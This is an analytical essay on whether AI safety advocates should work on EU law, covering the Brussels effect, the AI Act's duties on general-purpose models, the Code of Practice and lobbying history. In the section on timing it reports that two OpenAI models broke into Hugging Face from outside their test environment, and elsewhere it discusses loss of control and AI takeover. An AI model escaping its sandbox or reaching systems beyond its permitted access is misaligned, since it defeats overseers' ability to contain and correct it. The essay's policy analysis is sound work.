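# The Brussels Effect as a Strategy for AI Safety Advocates

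## The Brussels effect and the EU's duties on frontier developers

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU, either because companies choose to follow them elsewhere or because other governments copy them into their own laws. Some AI safety advocates argue that this effect makes Brussels the best place to seek binding duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Safety advocates here are people and organisations that seek policy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, meaning mass casualties, comparable damage, or loss of human control over AI.

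AI safety advocates have limited money, staff and political capital, and a specialist who spends a year on an EU consultation cannot spend the same year on a California bill or a treaty. Most leading developers are American, which seems a reason to work on American law. The case for working on EU law is that it might change how those companies behave in the United States without any act of Congress. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that if EU rules are likely to spread, helping to shape them matters well beyond Europe.

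### Two ways for a rule to travel

The theory comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU could export its standards without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about her later book on the subject, Bradford distinguished two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies adapt to EU standards to gain access to the EU market, and apply the same standards in other countries to avoid the cost of running several regimes. The de facto effect covers only what companies do outside the EU without a local law requiring it, since following an EU rule for European customers is ordinary legal compliance.

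In the de jure form, other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU rule. According to Bradford, they might do this because local companies that already comply lobby for a similar law, and because EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, which helps governments with fewer specialists. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the EU can promote its model in international negotiations or tie its adoption to trade.

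Bradford sets five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions able to regulate it, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Production must also be hard to divide, so that companies prefer to make one version for the whole world rather than a separate one for Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, meets the last condition because it requires companies to build privacy into a product's design. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, credits the GDPR with both forms of the effect, since Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

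Scholars disagree about whether AI will follow the same path. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both forms of the effect for parts of the AI Act. They were most confident about products such as medical devices and some worker-management software, and said only that the large models underneath such products "may also" see a de facto effect. Crum is more doubtful. Privacy law dealt with fairly well-specified harms, but the risks of AI are still uncertain, so Crum expects governments to watch one another and borrow selectively, with no single rule-setter. Bradford's 2023 book named AI as a possible next frontier for the effect, but Crum points out that it does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model. The best evidence for the theory therefore comes from privacy, and its most detailed application to AI mostly concerns a different part of the law from the one safety advocates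 care about.

### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A model is a component, and according to European Commission guidance, it becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

The rules for AI systems depend mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or assisting in surgery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data and arrange human oversight. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make clear to users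 that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems carry no duties, and an estimate from the time of the proposal put their share at 85%.

These tiers fit frontier models badly because a frontier model has no single purpose. The same model can be part of a high-risk recruitment tool and a video game that is not high-risk. The final Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, with duties that apply to the model itself, whatever customers build with it.

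As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on this chapter normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. Under Article 2 (current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the Act applies wherever the provider is based, so a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou is covered once it places a model on the EU market.

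"Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app. The Commission also counts a company's internal use of a model if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. That exception matters for catastrophic risk because a developer may run its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

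The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. Each provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Apart from the copyright policy, these are duties to document and disclose, and none of them requires a company to make a dangerous model safer.

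### The duties on the most capable models

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* classifies these models by capability, and presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. A Commission question-and-answer document from early 2025 put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies were then developing such models.

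A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can challenge the presumption in the same notice by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. Open-source release excuses providers of ordinary models from some of the paperwork, but it does not exempt providers of these models.

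The duties themselves are short. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online copy of the Act that this AI safety non-profit maintains, lists four. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these arise from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
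- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate matters most to safety advocates because it requires developers to reduce the danger as well as test for it and report on it. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists the large-scale harms the European Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much, which evaluations count or how many days developers have to report an incident.

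Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool drafted by independent experts in consultation with many interested parties. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might also shape expectations elsewhere.

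The chapter turns the Act's general requirements into steps that officials can check. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a Dutch commentary, describes the Model Report as the most notable commitment. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office this report, which describes the model, the risks assessed and the mitigations applied. Signatories also commit to protecting unreleased model parameters, including from insiders. The chapter sets a timetable for the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory reports a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of that.

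Signing the Code is optional, but a company that stays out must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other adequate way. Signatories get a simpler way to show compliance and more legal certainty, though adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

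### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission's original proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that amendments might add some. Lawmakers set different start dates for different parts of the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* sets out.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
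| Spring 2024 | The EU adopts it, with a chapter on general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 8 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus amends the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers begin |
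| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

For a year, frontier developers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

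### The strategy as a chain

An advocate who puts resources into Brussels to make frontier AI safer worldwide is relying on five conditions. First, advocates must be able to change what the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines require. Second, the rules must cover catastrophic risks and apply early enough, including while a developer is still using a model only in-house. Third, the AI Office must be able to enforce the rules, which requires it to tell whether a company has met its duty to mitigate risks. Fourth, companies must apply the rules outside Europe, or other governments must copy them. Fifth, the rules must last, which is uncertain because lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and can amend it again.

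One weak link limits the whole chain. If, for illustration, the five links were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three. If one of them had only a 20% chance, the figure would drop to about 8%, and no improvement in the other four could lift it above 20%. Real links are not independent, because lax enforcement in Europe would also give companies less reason to apply the rules elsewhere. They are also not all-or-nothing, because duties that never spread would still bind developers for the models they sell in the EU. Even so, an advocate with a fixed budget would achieve little by spending another year improving the text of the Code if the AI Office cannot enforce it.

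## The argument for investing in EU rulemaking, and how to weigh it

Safety advocates began debating whether to work on EU law before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Much of the debate took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways to do good. *Collection of work on ‘Should you focus on the EU’*, an index last updated in January 2023, lists 14 contributions, the earliest from 2019. Several authors warned that they had written quickly or were not experts, and none could know how the EU would treat frontier developers, but together they set out most of the arguments that supporters and critics still use.

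### Why supporters chose Brussels

*How Europe might matter for AI governance* (Torges, 2019) starts with the EU's direct influence over companies such as Google and Facebook, which do business in Europe and might apply its rules everywhere. Torges added that a rule could matter even if companies followed it only in Europe, because complying might slow their progress on capabilities. European countries also have more say in international bodies than their populations would suggest, and other governments sometimes copy EU laws.

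Even so, Torges called the general reasons for working in Europe "fairly weak" and thought the best case was personal fit. Many US government jobs are open only to citizens, and AI companies have few policy posts, so a European might achieve more at home than by competing for work in Washington. That is a good reason for some people to choose Brussels, but it doesn't give funders a reason to prefer Brussels if they can hire in any country.

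By 2022 supporters could also point to timing, since the Commission had published its proposal and the European Parliament and the national governments were negotiating amendments. Terms such as "robustness" and "general purpose" still lacked legal definitions. Supporters expected the first definitions to last, because lawmakers seldom reopen a finished law and other governments might start from the same text. They also expected EU lawmakers to be receptive, because European consumers seemed to want trustworthy products, the EU treaties include the precautionary principle, and a region with few leading developers had less to lose from strict rules. Only a handful of people were working on EU law out of concern about catastrophic risk, so one more might also make a noticeable difference.

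Aird (2022), in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, thought newcomers paid too much attention to the Brussels effect and too little to other ways in which EU law could matter. EU officials can use diplomacy to make a policy seem normal. Advocates can also test rules in the EU, learning which ones work and which companies object before they propose something similar in the United States, Britain or China. Aird considered mistakes in Europe less harmful because the EU was unlikely to lead in AI development. But Aird thought the EU was probably getting enough attention already, and did not call for more people to move to Brussels.

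Chiara's later post, *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, also supported European work, presenting it as a complement to American and British efforts. In 2026 the head of the French think tank CeSIA argued the case more insistently in *The current bottleneck is political will*. That post cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. By 2025 the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists were working on EU digital policy, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The author guessed that perhaps five people in France were meeting policymakers and journalists about AI safety, and doubted that many more in Brussels spoke candidly about catastrophic risk.

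The author runs an organisation that does this kind of work and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The lobbying figures support the claim that few people make the case for safety, but a small group may often lose in a field with 890 lobbyists.

### Why critics looked elsewhere

The most common objection was that EU policies would have less influence because the EU's companies and researchers trail those of the United States and China. The Act partly answers this by also covering foreign companies. But access to European customers gives the EU leverage only while a company thinks European revenue is worth the cost and delay of complying. Some critics expected a race in which the first developer to build a far more capable system would gain most of the profit and power. In such a race, a company might leave Europe to save a few months. The objection is weaker if progress is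 gradual and several companies with similar models need revenue from customers to fund their next models.

The EU also has little influence over military projects. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon's research agencies. If a government programme produces the most dangerous systems, European product rules will hardly affect it.

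Critics also doubted that the EU could act in time. A law takes years to negotiate, and then companies take more years to change how they work. The EU also has no equivalent of a US executive order for emergencies. Supporters replied that this was a reason to set up a regulator early, because it could then act quickly when needed.

The objection about China is that strict EU rules might delay American developers and leave their Chinese rivals largely unaffected, because American companies earn more in Europe than Chinese ones do. This matters most if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, because then the main question is who controls it. If control is hard, a careless American developer is dangerous too, and the case for slowing it down is stronger. The objection also assumes that the rules cause a real delay. A commenter in the forum discussion *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused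 European Union* disputed this, arguing that rules aimed at AI safety are unlikely to significantly burden companies developing frontier models.

Some critics worried that policy work in general could do harm. Warnings about very powerful AI might persuade governments to race for it, and once safety becomes a political issue, companies and parties have reasons to fund research that suits their side, as the tobacco industry did with research on cancer. *The current bottleneck is political will* discusses two related objections. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that early action will lock in bad rules, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo warns that raising alarm without concrete proposals can encourage people to race and to found new AI companies. CeSIA's head replies to Ngo that advocates now have concrete requests, including support for enforcing the Code of Practice. The disagreement with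 Ball is mostly about how likely an AI takeover is. If the chance is close to 50%, as the post supposes, a flawed law is a minor harm by comparison, but someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely has much less reason to accept such a law.

A short exchange below Torges's post comes closest to the real disagreement. One reader said the first reason to take an interest in Europe was its enthusiasm for regulation. Torges asked whether that made Europe more important than the United States or China, since a think tank has to choose which capital to open its office in. The reader said no. Most arguments in the debate show that EU law matters somewhat, which is compatible with American law mattering more.

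### How long copying takes

Early legislation helps only if other governments copy it soon enough. In *How long till Brussels?*, Yadav (2022) tried to measure the "Brussels gap", the time between the EU's enactment of a rule and its emulation elsewhere. For each of three measures, Yadav subtracted the year the EU introduced it from the year another country introduced a similar law or, for the third measure, a company signed up.

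| EU measure | Followers and gap in years |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, 2016 | Japan 1; California 2; United Kingdom 2; Brazil 2; China 4; India 6 |
| REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, 2006 | China 4; South Korea 7; United States 10; India 16 (draft) |
| Code of conduct on online hate speech, 2016 | Snapchat 2; TikTok 4; a third company 5 |

The median delay is two years for privacy law and eight and a half for chemicals. The AI Act was adopted in 2024, so delays of the same length would end in 2026 and around the end of 2032. Yadav concluded that a worldwide regime could take a long time, but that the wait might be shorter in the places with the strongest AI research.

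The figures support that conclusion only loosely. Yadav chose cases in which copying had happened, so the average leaves out countries that never followed the EU. The fact that one law came after another does not prove that lawmakers copied it. Britain passed its 2018 data protection law while it was still an EU member and the GDPR applied there directly, so that case is not an example of spread. The hate-speech cases do not measure a de facto Brussels effect either, because a company that signs an EU code may still follow it only in Europe. The record for the United States, the country that matters most for frontier AI, is not encouraging. It took ten years to amend its chemicals law, and its only entry for privacy is a state law.

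### How the premises have held up

Supporters were right that the draft Act was open to change, since lawmakers added the whole chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission's proposal. They were less right that early rules would last, since the AI Omnibus amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force, though it did not change the start dates of the rules for general-purpose models.

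The political climate has become less favourable. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a radical change in the EU's approach to innovation and regulation so that Europe could compete. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes a similar shift among governments more widely, from an "AI Safety Summit" in Britain in 2023 to an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025. CeSIA's head reports that even the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, mainly led to a push for European sovereignty, with safety a lower priority.

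People who take catastrophic risk seriously have gained positions in Brussels. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. According to Uuk, the panel of scientists that advises on the Act is chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longtime researcher on extreme risks from AI, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, an early advocate of EU work on AI safety. Their presence supports the argument that an early start would bring influence later, but it weakens the argument from scarcity, since a newcomer no longer joins an almost empty field. It also gives opponents something to attack. Bertuzzi describes a contest between effective altruists and a rival tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights.

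The critics have proved more accurate than the supporters about Europe's role in developing AI. In 2019 Torges saw DeepMind, which is based in London, as a possible source of European influence, but noted that Brexit would leave that influence to Britain alone. Britain left the EU in 2020. The developers that the Act most needs to reach are still mainly American and Chinese.

The record on timing favours the critics but doesn't settle the question. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. The month before, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining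 that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Serious incidents had therefore begun before the regulator could compel anyone to answer questions about them. But the powers now exist, and an advocate who gave up in 2022 because legislation was too slow would have missed the chance to shape them.

There is less evidence on the American and Chinese premise. *First Glances*, a series of short notes from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reported in October 2026 that China had moved to restrict foreign use of its AI models. If Chinese developers sell less in Europe, EU law will have less influence over them, which is the imbalance critics feared. The restrictions do not show whether the Act has slowed any American developer.

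AI policy has become politicised, but the cause is unclear. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that this calls for more advocacy, because the partisanship already exists and silence would not undo it. Advocates won their early successes by shaping people's first encounters with AI, but Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that more effort on the same approach will not bring those conditions back.

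### A simple model

These arguments pull in different directions, and a list of them does not show how much each one matters. An expected-value model makes the comparison easier. Suppose advocates are pressing for one new duty on frontier developers in EU law. The value of their work is:

**Net value = I × E × C × G × R − B**

- I is the added chance that the EU adopts the duty because of their work.
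- E is the chance that the AI Office enforces it.
- C is the share of catastrophic risk that the duty reaches.
- G is the share of frontier developers' worldwide activity that follows it.
- R is the value of a duty that covers all catastrophic risk and that every developer obeys everywhere.
- B is the expected cost of any backlash.

Each factor is conditional on those before it. G, for example, is the share of activity that would follow a duty the EU had adopted and was enforcing. Enforcement might raise that share, because companies take an enforced rule more seriously, or lower it, if strict enforcement led them to keep their best models out of Europe.

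The numbers in this example are invented. Advocates raise the chance that a duty is adopted by five percentage points, the duty has a 50% chance of being enforced, it covers 40% of the risk, and 60% of worldwide activity follows it. The gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × R = 0.006 R, or 0.6% of the value of a perfect global duty. That can still be very valuable, since R includes preventing mass deaths.

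Now suppose that the same work makes an equivalent US duty one percentage point less likely, perhaps because American politicians come to see such duties as a European idea. The US duty scores higher on the other factors (0.7 for E, 0.6 for C and 0.9 for G), assuming that a government can enforce more and reach more when the main developers are on its own soil. The loss is 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.00378 R, or 63% of the gain, which leaves a net value of 0.00222 R. If the US duty became about 1.6 percentage points less likely, the loss would cancel the European gain.

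On the same figures, one percentage point on the US duty is worth 0.00378 R and one point on the EU duty 0.0012 R, so Brussels is the better place to work only if the same effort would move EU law more than about three times as far as US law. Supporters who think Congress is almost immovable can accept that condition and still prefer Brussels.

### Which factor matters most

Because the model multiplies its first four factors, a 10% increase in any of them raises the gain by 10%, but some factors are more uncertain than others. The next table varies one number at a time over an invented range and keeps the rest of the example unchanged, including the loss from the US duty becoming less likely.

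| What varies | Range | Net value at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| I, added chance of adoption | 0.005 to 0.15 | −0.0032 R to 0.0142 R |
| B, effect on the US duty | 2 points less likely to 1 point more likely | −0.0016 R to 0.0098 R |
| E, enforcement | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.0014 R to 0.0058 R |
| G, worldwide reach | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.0018 R to 0.0052 R |
| C, share of risk | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.0008 R to 0.0052 R |

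I matters most here because its range is the widest and seems hard to narrow much. Many groups press for the same clause, officials rarely say whose meeting changed their minds, and nobody can observe the law that would have passed without a given advocate. CeSIA's head concedes that the effect of advocacy is "mostly illegible". Evidence on the other factors is easier to find. For E, observers can count staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. For G, they can compare what companies do in different countries. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, expected in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) that large US companies would stay in the EU market and generally comply even at home.

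B comes second because it can be positive or negative. An EU duty might make a US duty more likely by giving American legislators a text to copy and companies a reason to want the same rule in both places. In the example, changing the effect from one point less likely to one point more likely more than quadruples the net value, from 0.00222 R to 0.00978 R. People who expect a de jure Brussels effect and people who fear a backlash therefore disagree about the sign of B.

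The row for G shows how much the strategy relies on the Brussels effect. If Europe accounted for a fifth of developers' activity and no company followed the duty outside Europe, G would be 0.2. The gain would then be 0.002 R, less than the assumed loss in the United States. Without that loss, the work would still be worthwhile, though only a third as valuable as in the original example.

### What the model leaves out

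The model treats R as fixed, but its value depends on when the duty takes effect. A duty that takes effect after half of the danger has passed can prevent at most the other half. The critics' point about timelines and Yadav's gap both affect the calculation through R. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years should cut R sharply for any law that has not yet been proposed. R could also be negative, in which case wider spread would make matters worse. This could happen if the duty commits companies to a test that stops being useful and discourages them from adopting a better one.

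It also treats the EU and US duties as separate. If both passed, companies would already be doing much of what the second one required, so the two together would be worth less than the sum of their separate values. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that, at the current scale, each extra advocate achieves more than the one before, because a policymaker tends to act only after hearing the same message from several independent people. The usual assumption is that each achieves less. If the paper is right, one advocate might achieve almost nothing where five would succeed, and a funder should either support a group or support no one.

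Some benefits do not depend on the duty passing. An advocate who loses a vote in Brussels may still learn how companies respond to a proposal, which is the value of Aird's testing ground, and can use that knowledge in another country. Years of work on the AI Act also build skills, contacts and credibility, though these may be worth less in Washington than in Brussels. Having trusted people in place also lets advocates act later. CeSIA's head recalls being too slow to use the attention that followed Mythos, and wants the analysis and relationships ready before the next such event.

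Personal fit changes the comparison more directly. The calculation for the US duty assumes that the advocate could have worked on it. For a European who cannot take a job in the US government, the realistic alternative may be a national ministry or technical research, in which case it is irrelevant that a percentage point in Washington is worth three times as much. A foundation that can fund either an American or a European group still has to make the comparison.

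## What safety advocates have won in Brussels so far

The strategy depends first on whether advocates can change EU rules, which is also the hardest factor in the model to estimate. The best evidence comes from the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission left these models out of its 2021 proposal. Lawmakers and outside experts wrote the rules over the next four years, while safety advocates, companies and human-rights groups tried to influence them.

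### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission deliberately left general-purpose AI undefined. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a Corporate Europe Observatory report, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need for a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated". Under that approach, companies that built high-risk products on a large model would have duties, but the model's developer would have none. The Council, where national governments negotiate, added the concept to a draft in November 2021. But as of March 2022, the draft text would have exempted general-purpose systems from regulation altogether, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022).

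The Future of Life Institute, which publishes that newsletter, wanted developers themselves to carry duties. It had started work in Brussels in May 2021 with a team of two. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk put the shortage of people working on their concerns first among the obstacles they faced. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, cites an estimate that the technology industry, which opposed them, was spending over €97 million a year on lobbying the EU.

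In March 2022 the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, asked the European Parliament to apply Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to general-purpose systems. The institute then held a workshop for parliamentary assistants, who, one of them told Schyns, do much of the drafting. In May, France, then chairing the Council, proposed bringing these systems into the Act. Its text required accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a risk management system. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the proposal under the heading "France backs major FLI position".

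The timing supports the institute's claim to some influence. France acted six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians had heard of large language models, and soon after the institute had made its case to Parliament. NEWS.am, relaying a Politico article from November 2022, reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of the institute's arguments, and that most people agreed the institute had been effective. It achieved this without being among the ten most frequent visitors in the lobby meetings recorded by members of the European Parliament (MEPs). By January 2023 MEPs had recorded 1,012 such meetings on AI, and Google had the most, with 28, though most MEPs did not have to report their meetings.

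Other explanations are plausible. Article 15 was already part of the draft's rules for high-risk systems, so a government that wanted to cover general-purpose systems would probably have borrowed it without advice. Commission proposals also often change before becoming law. One participant in the *AMA* session cited a study of 2,200 proposals suggesting that those from the department behind the AI Act had a 40–55% chance of passing unchanged.

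Safety advocates also had allies with different concerns. The Greens and the Left in Parliament wanted to treat any system without a fixed purpose as high-risk. Timnit Gebru and other researchers known for work on discrimination and corporate power argued in AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* that the law must cover general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed in support. The Future of Life Institute itself backed a statement on discrimination and fairness by the European Digital Rights network.

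The early success was also incomplete. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the developers of general-purpose systems. Microsoft saw no need for a special section on these systems, and in September 2022 the US government warned the Council that the duties would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet. In December the Council asked the Commission to study the question and adapt the rules later, which delayed them by at least a year and a half. By February 2023 Parliament seemed likely to postpone the question too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributed this to industry lobbying.

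ChatGPT, released in November 2022, then made delay much harder to defend. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an academic article, describes how the sudden popularity of such systems set off a debate about whether they needed their own laws. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that put duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. It seems likely that ChatGPT would have led to some rules of this kind even if no safety advocate had worked in Brussels. But advocates had probably gained a head start by then, since lawmakers already had a definition to argue over, a French text to amend, and contacts who could explain why responsibility should fall on developers.

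### The dispute of late 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a final text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) called for third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that a product meets the rules. In general, people worried about catastrophic risk hoped that the Act would cover every sufficiently capable model, including open-source ones, and that the new AI Office could require tests for dangerous capabilities and better security, with the details worked out later.

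The main threat to these hopes came from two small European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In June 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, helped start a letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In August the founder of Aleph Alpha, which is German, met the whole German government at a cabinet retreat (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, and in November the three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had turned against the kind of rule it had introduced 18 months earlier. American companies wanted much the same outcome, but Mistral and Aleph Alpha could present themselves as Europe's chance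 to catch up.

Spain, which now chaired the Council, led the governments that wanted to keep foundation models in the Act. Tegmark and the AI researcher Gary Marcus campaigned publicly on the same side, amid open letters, newspaper articles and accusations that lobbyists had lied. After 36 hours of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties at both levels, including the stricter ones for the most capable open-source models. The institute did not get outside assessment, because the Act leaves developers to evaluate their own models. The Act also leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code.

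Campaigners judged the result very differently. Corporate Europe Observatory called the French, German and Italian resistance "largely successful" and thought most of the binding obligations had gone. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, praised the compute threshold as the most ambitious so far but warned of "glaring loopholes" and a law that might become a "paper tiger". A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, was more pleased. They thought fairly strong rules had survived determined opposition from industry and its allies in government, and took this as a good sign for AI regulation elsewhere.

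These judgements differ mainly because the groups wanted different things. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted firm protection of fundamental rights and copyright, but the deal left much of that to the code. People concerned with catastrophic risk got roughly what they wanted, which was separate duties for the most capable models and a regulator that could fill in the details.

It is harder to say how much of this advocates caused. Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models, and the Spanish government had its own reasons to finish the law during its presidency. The idea of a compute threshold was also circulating outside Brussels, and President Biden's executive order of 30 October used one of 10^26 operations. Advocates may have made it harder for the three governments to hold out, but Parliament could have refused to give way even without the advocates.

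In an online exchange soon after the deal, advocates disagreed about which of their methods had worked, and neither side could point to a clause that a particular method had secured. One argued that the public fight had mattered and that the field spent too much on research and too little on persuasion, but conceded that the effect of any one campaign is hard to know. The Open Philanthropy staff member agreed that persuasion was important, but thought it far from clear that people should have moved into it from policy research or direct work in Brussels.

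### Drafting the Code of Practice

Advocates had a more direct role in the Code of Practice, because several people with a background in AI safety helped write it. The AI Office invited experts to apply and appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) lists them by working group. Nine of the 13 led the three groups on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical measures. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor who works on evaluating AI models, chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, chaired the group on governance.

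The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who co-wrote the 2022 study on whether EU rules for AI would spread. Two others, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped build Britain's AI Safety Institute. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, called the Code a "major success" and treated the choice of chairs as an important reason for that success.

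The chairs had to satisfy about 1,000 participants and, in practice, the few companies whose signatures the Commission wanted.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Participants sent 354 written comments |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Separated "systemic risks" from weaker "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Made large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk and softened copyright duties; 16 safety commitments |
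| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Merged the safety duties into ten commitments |

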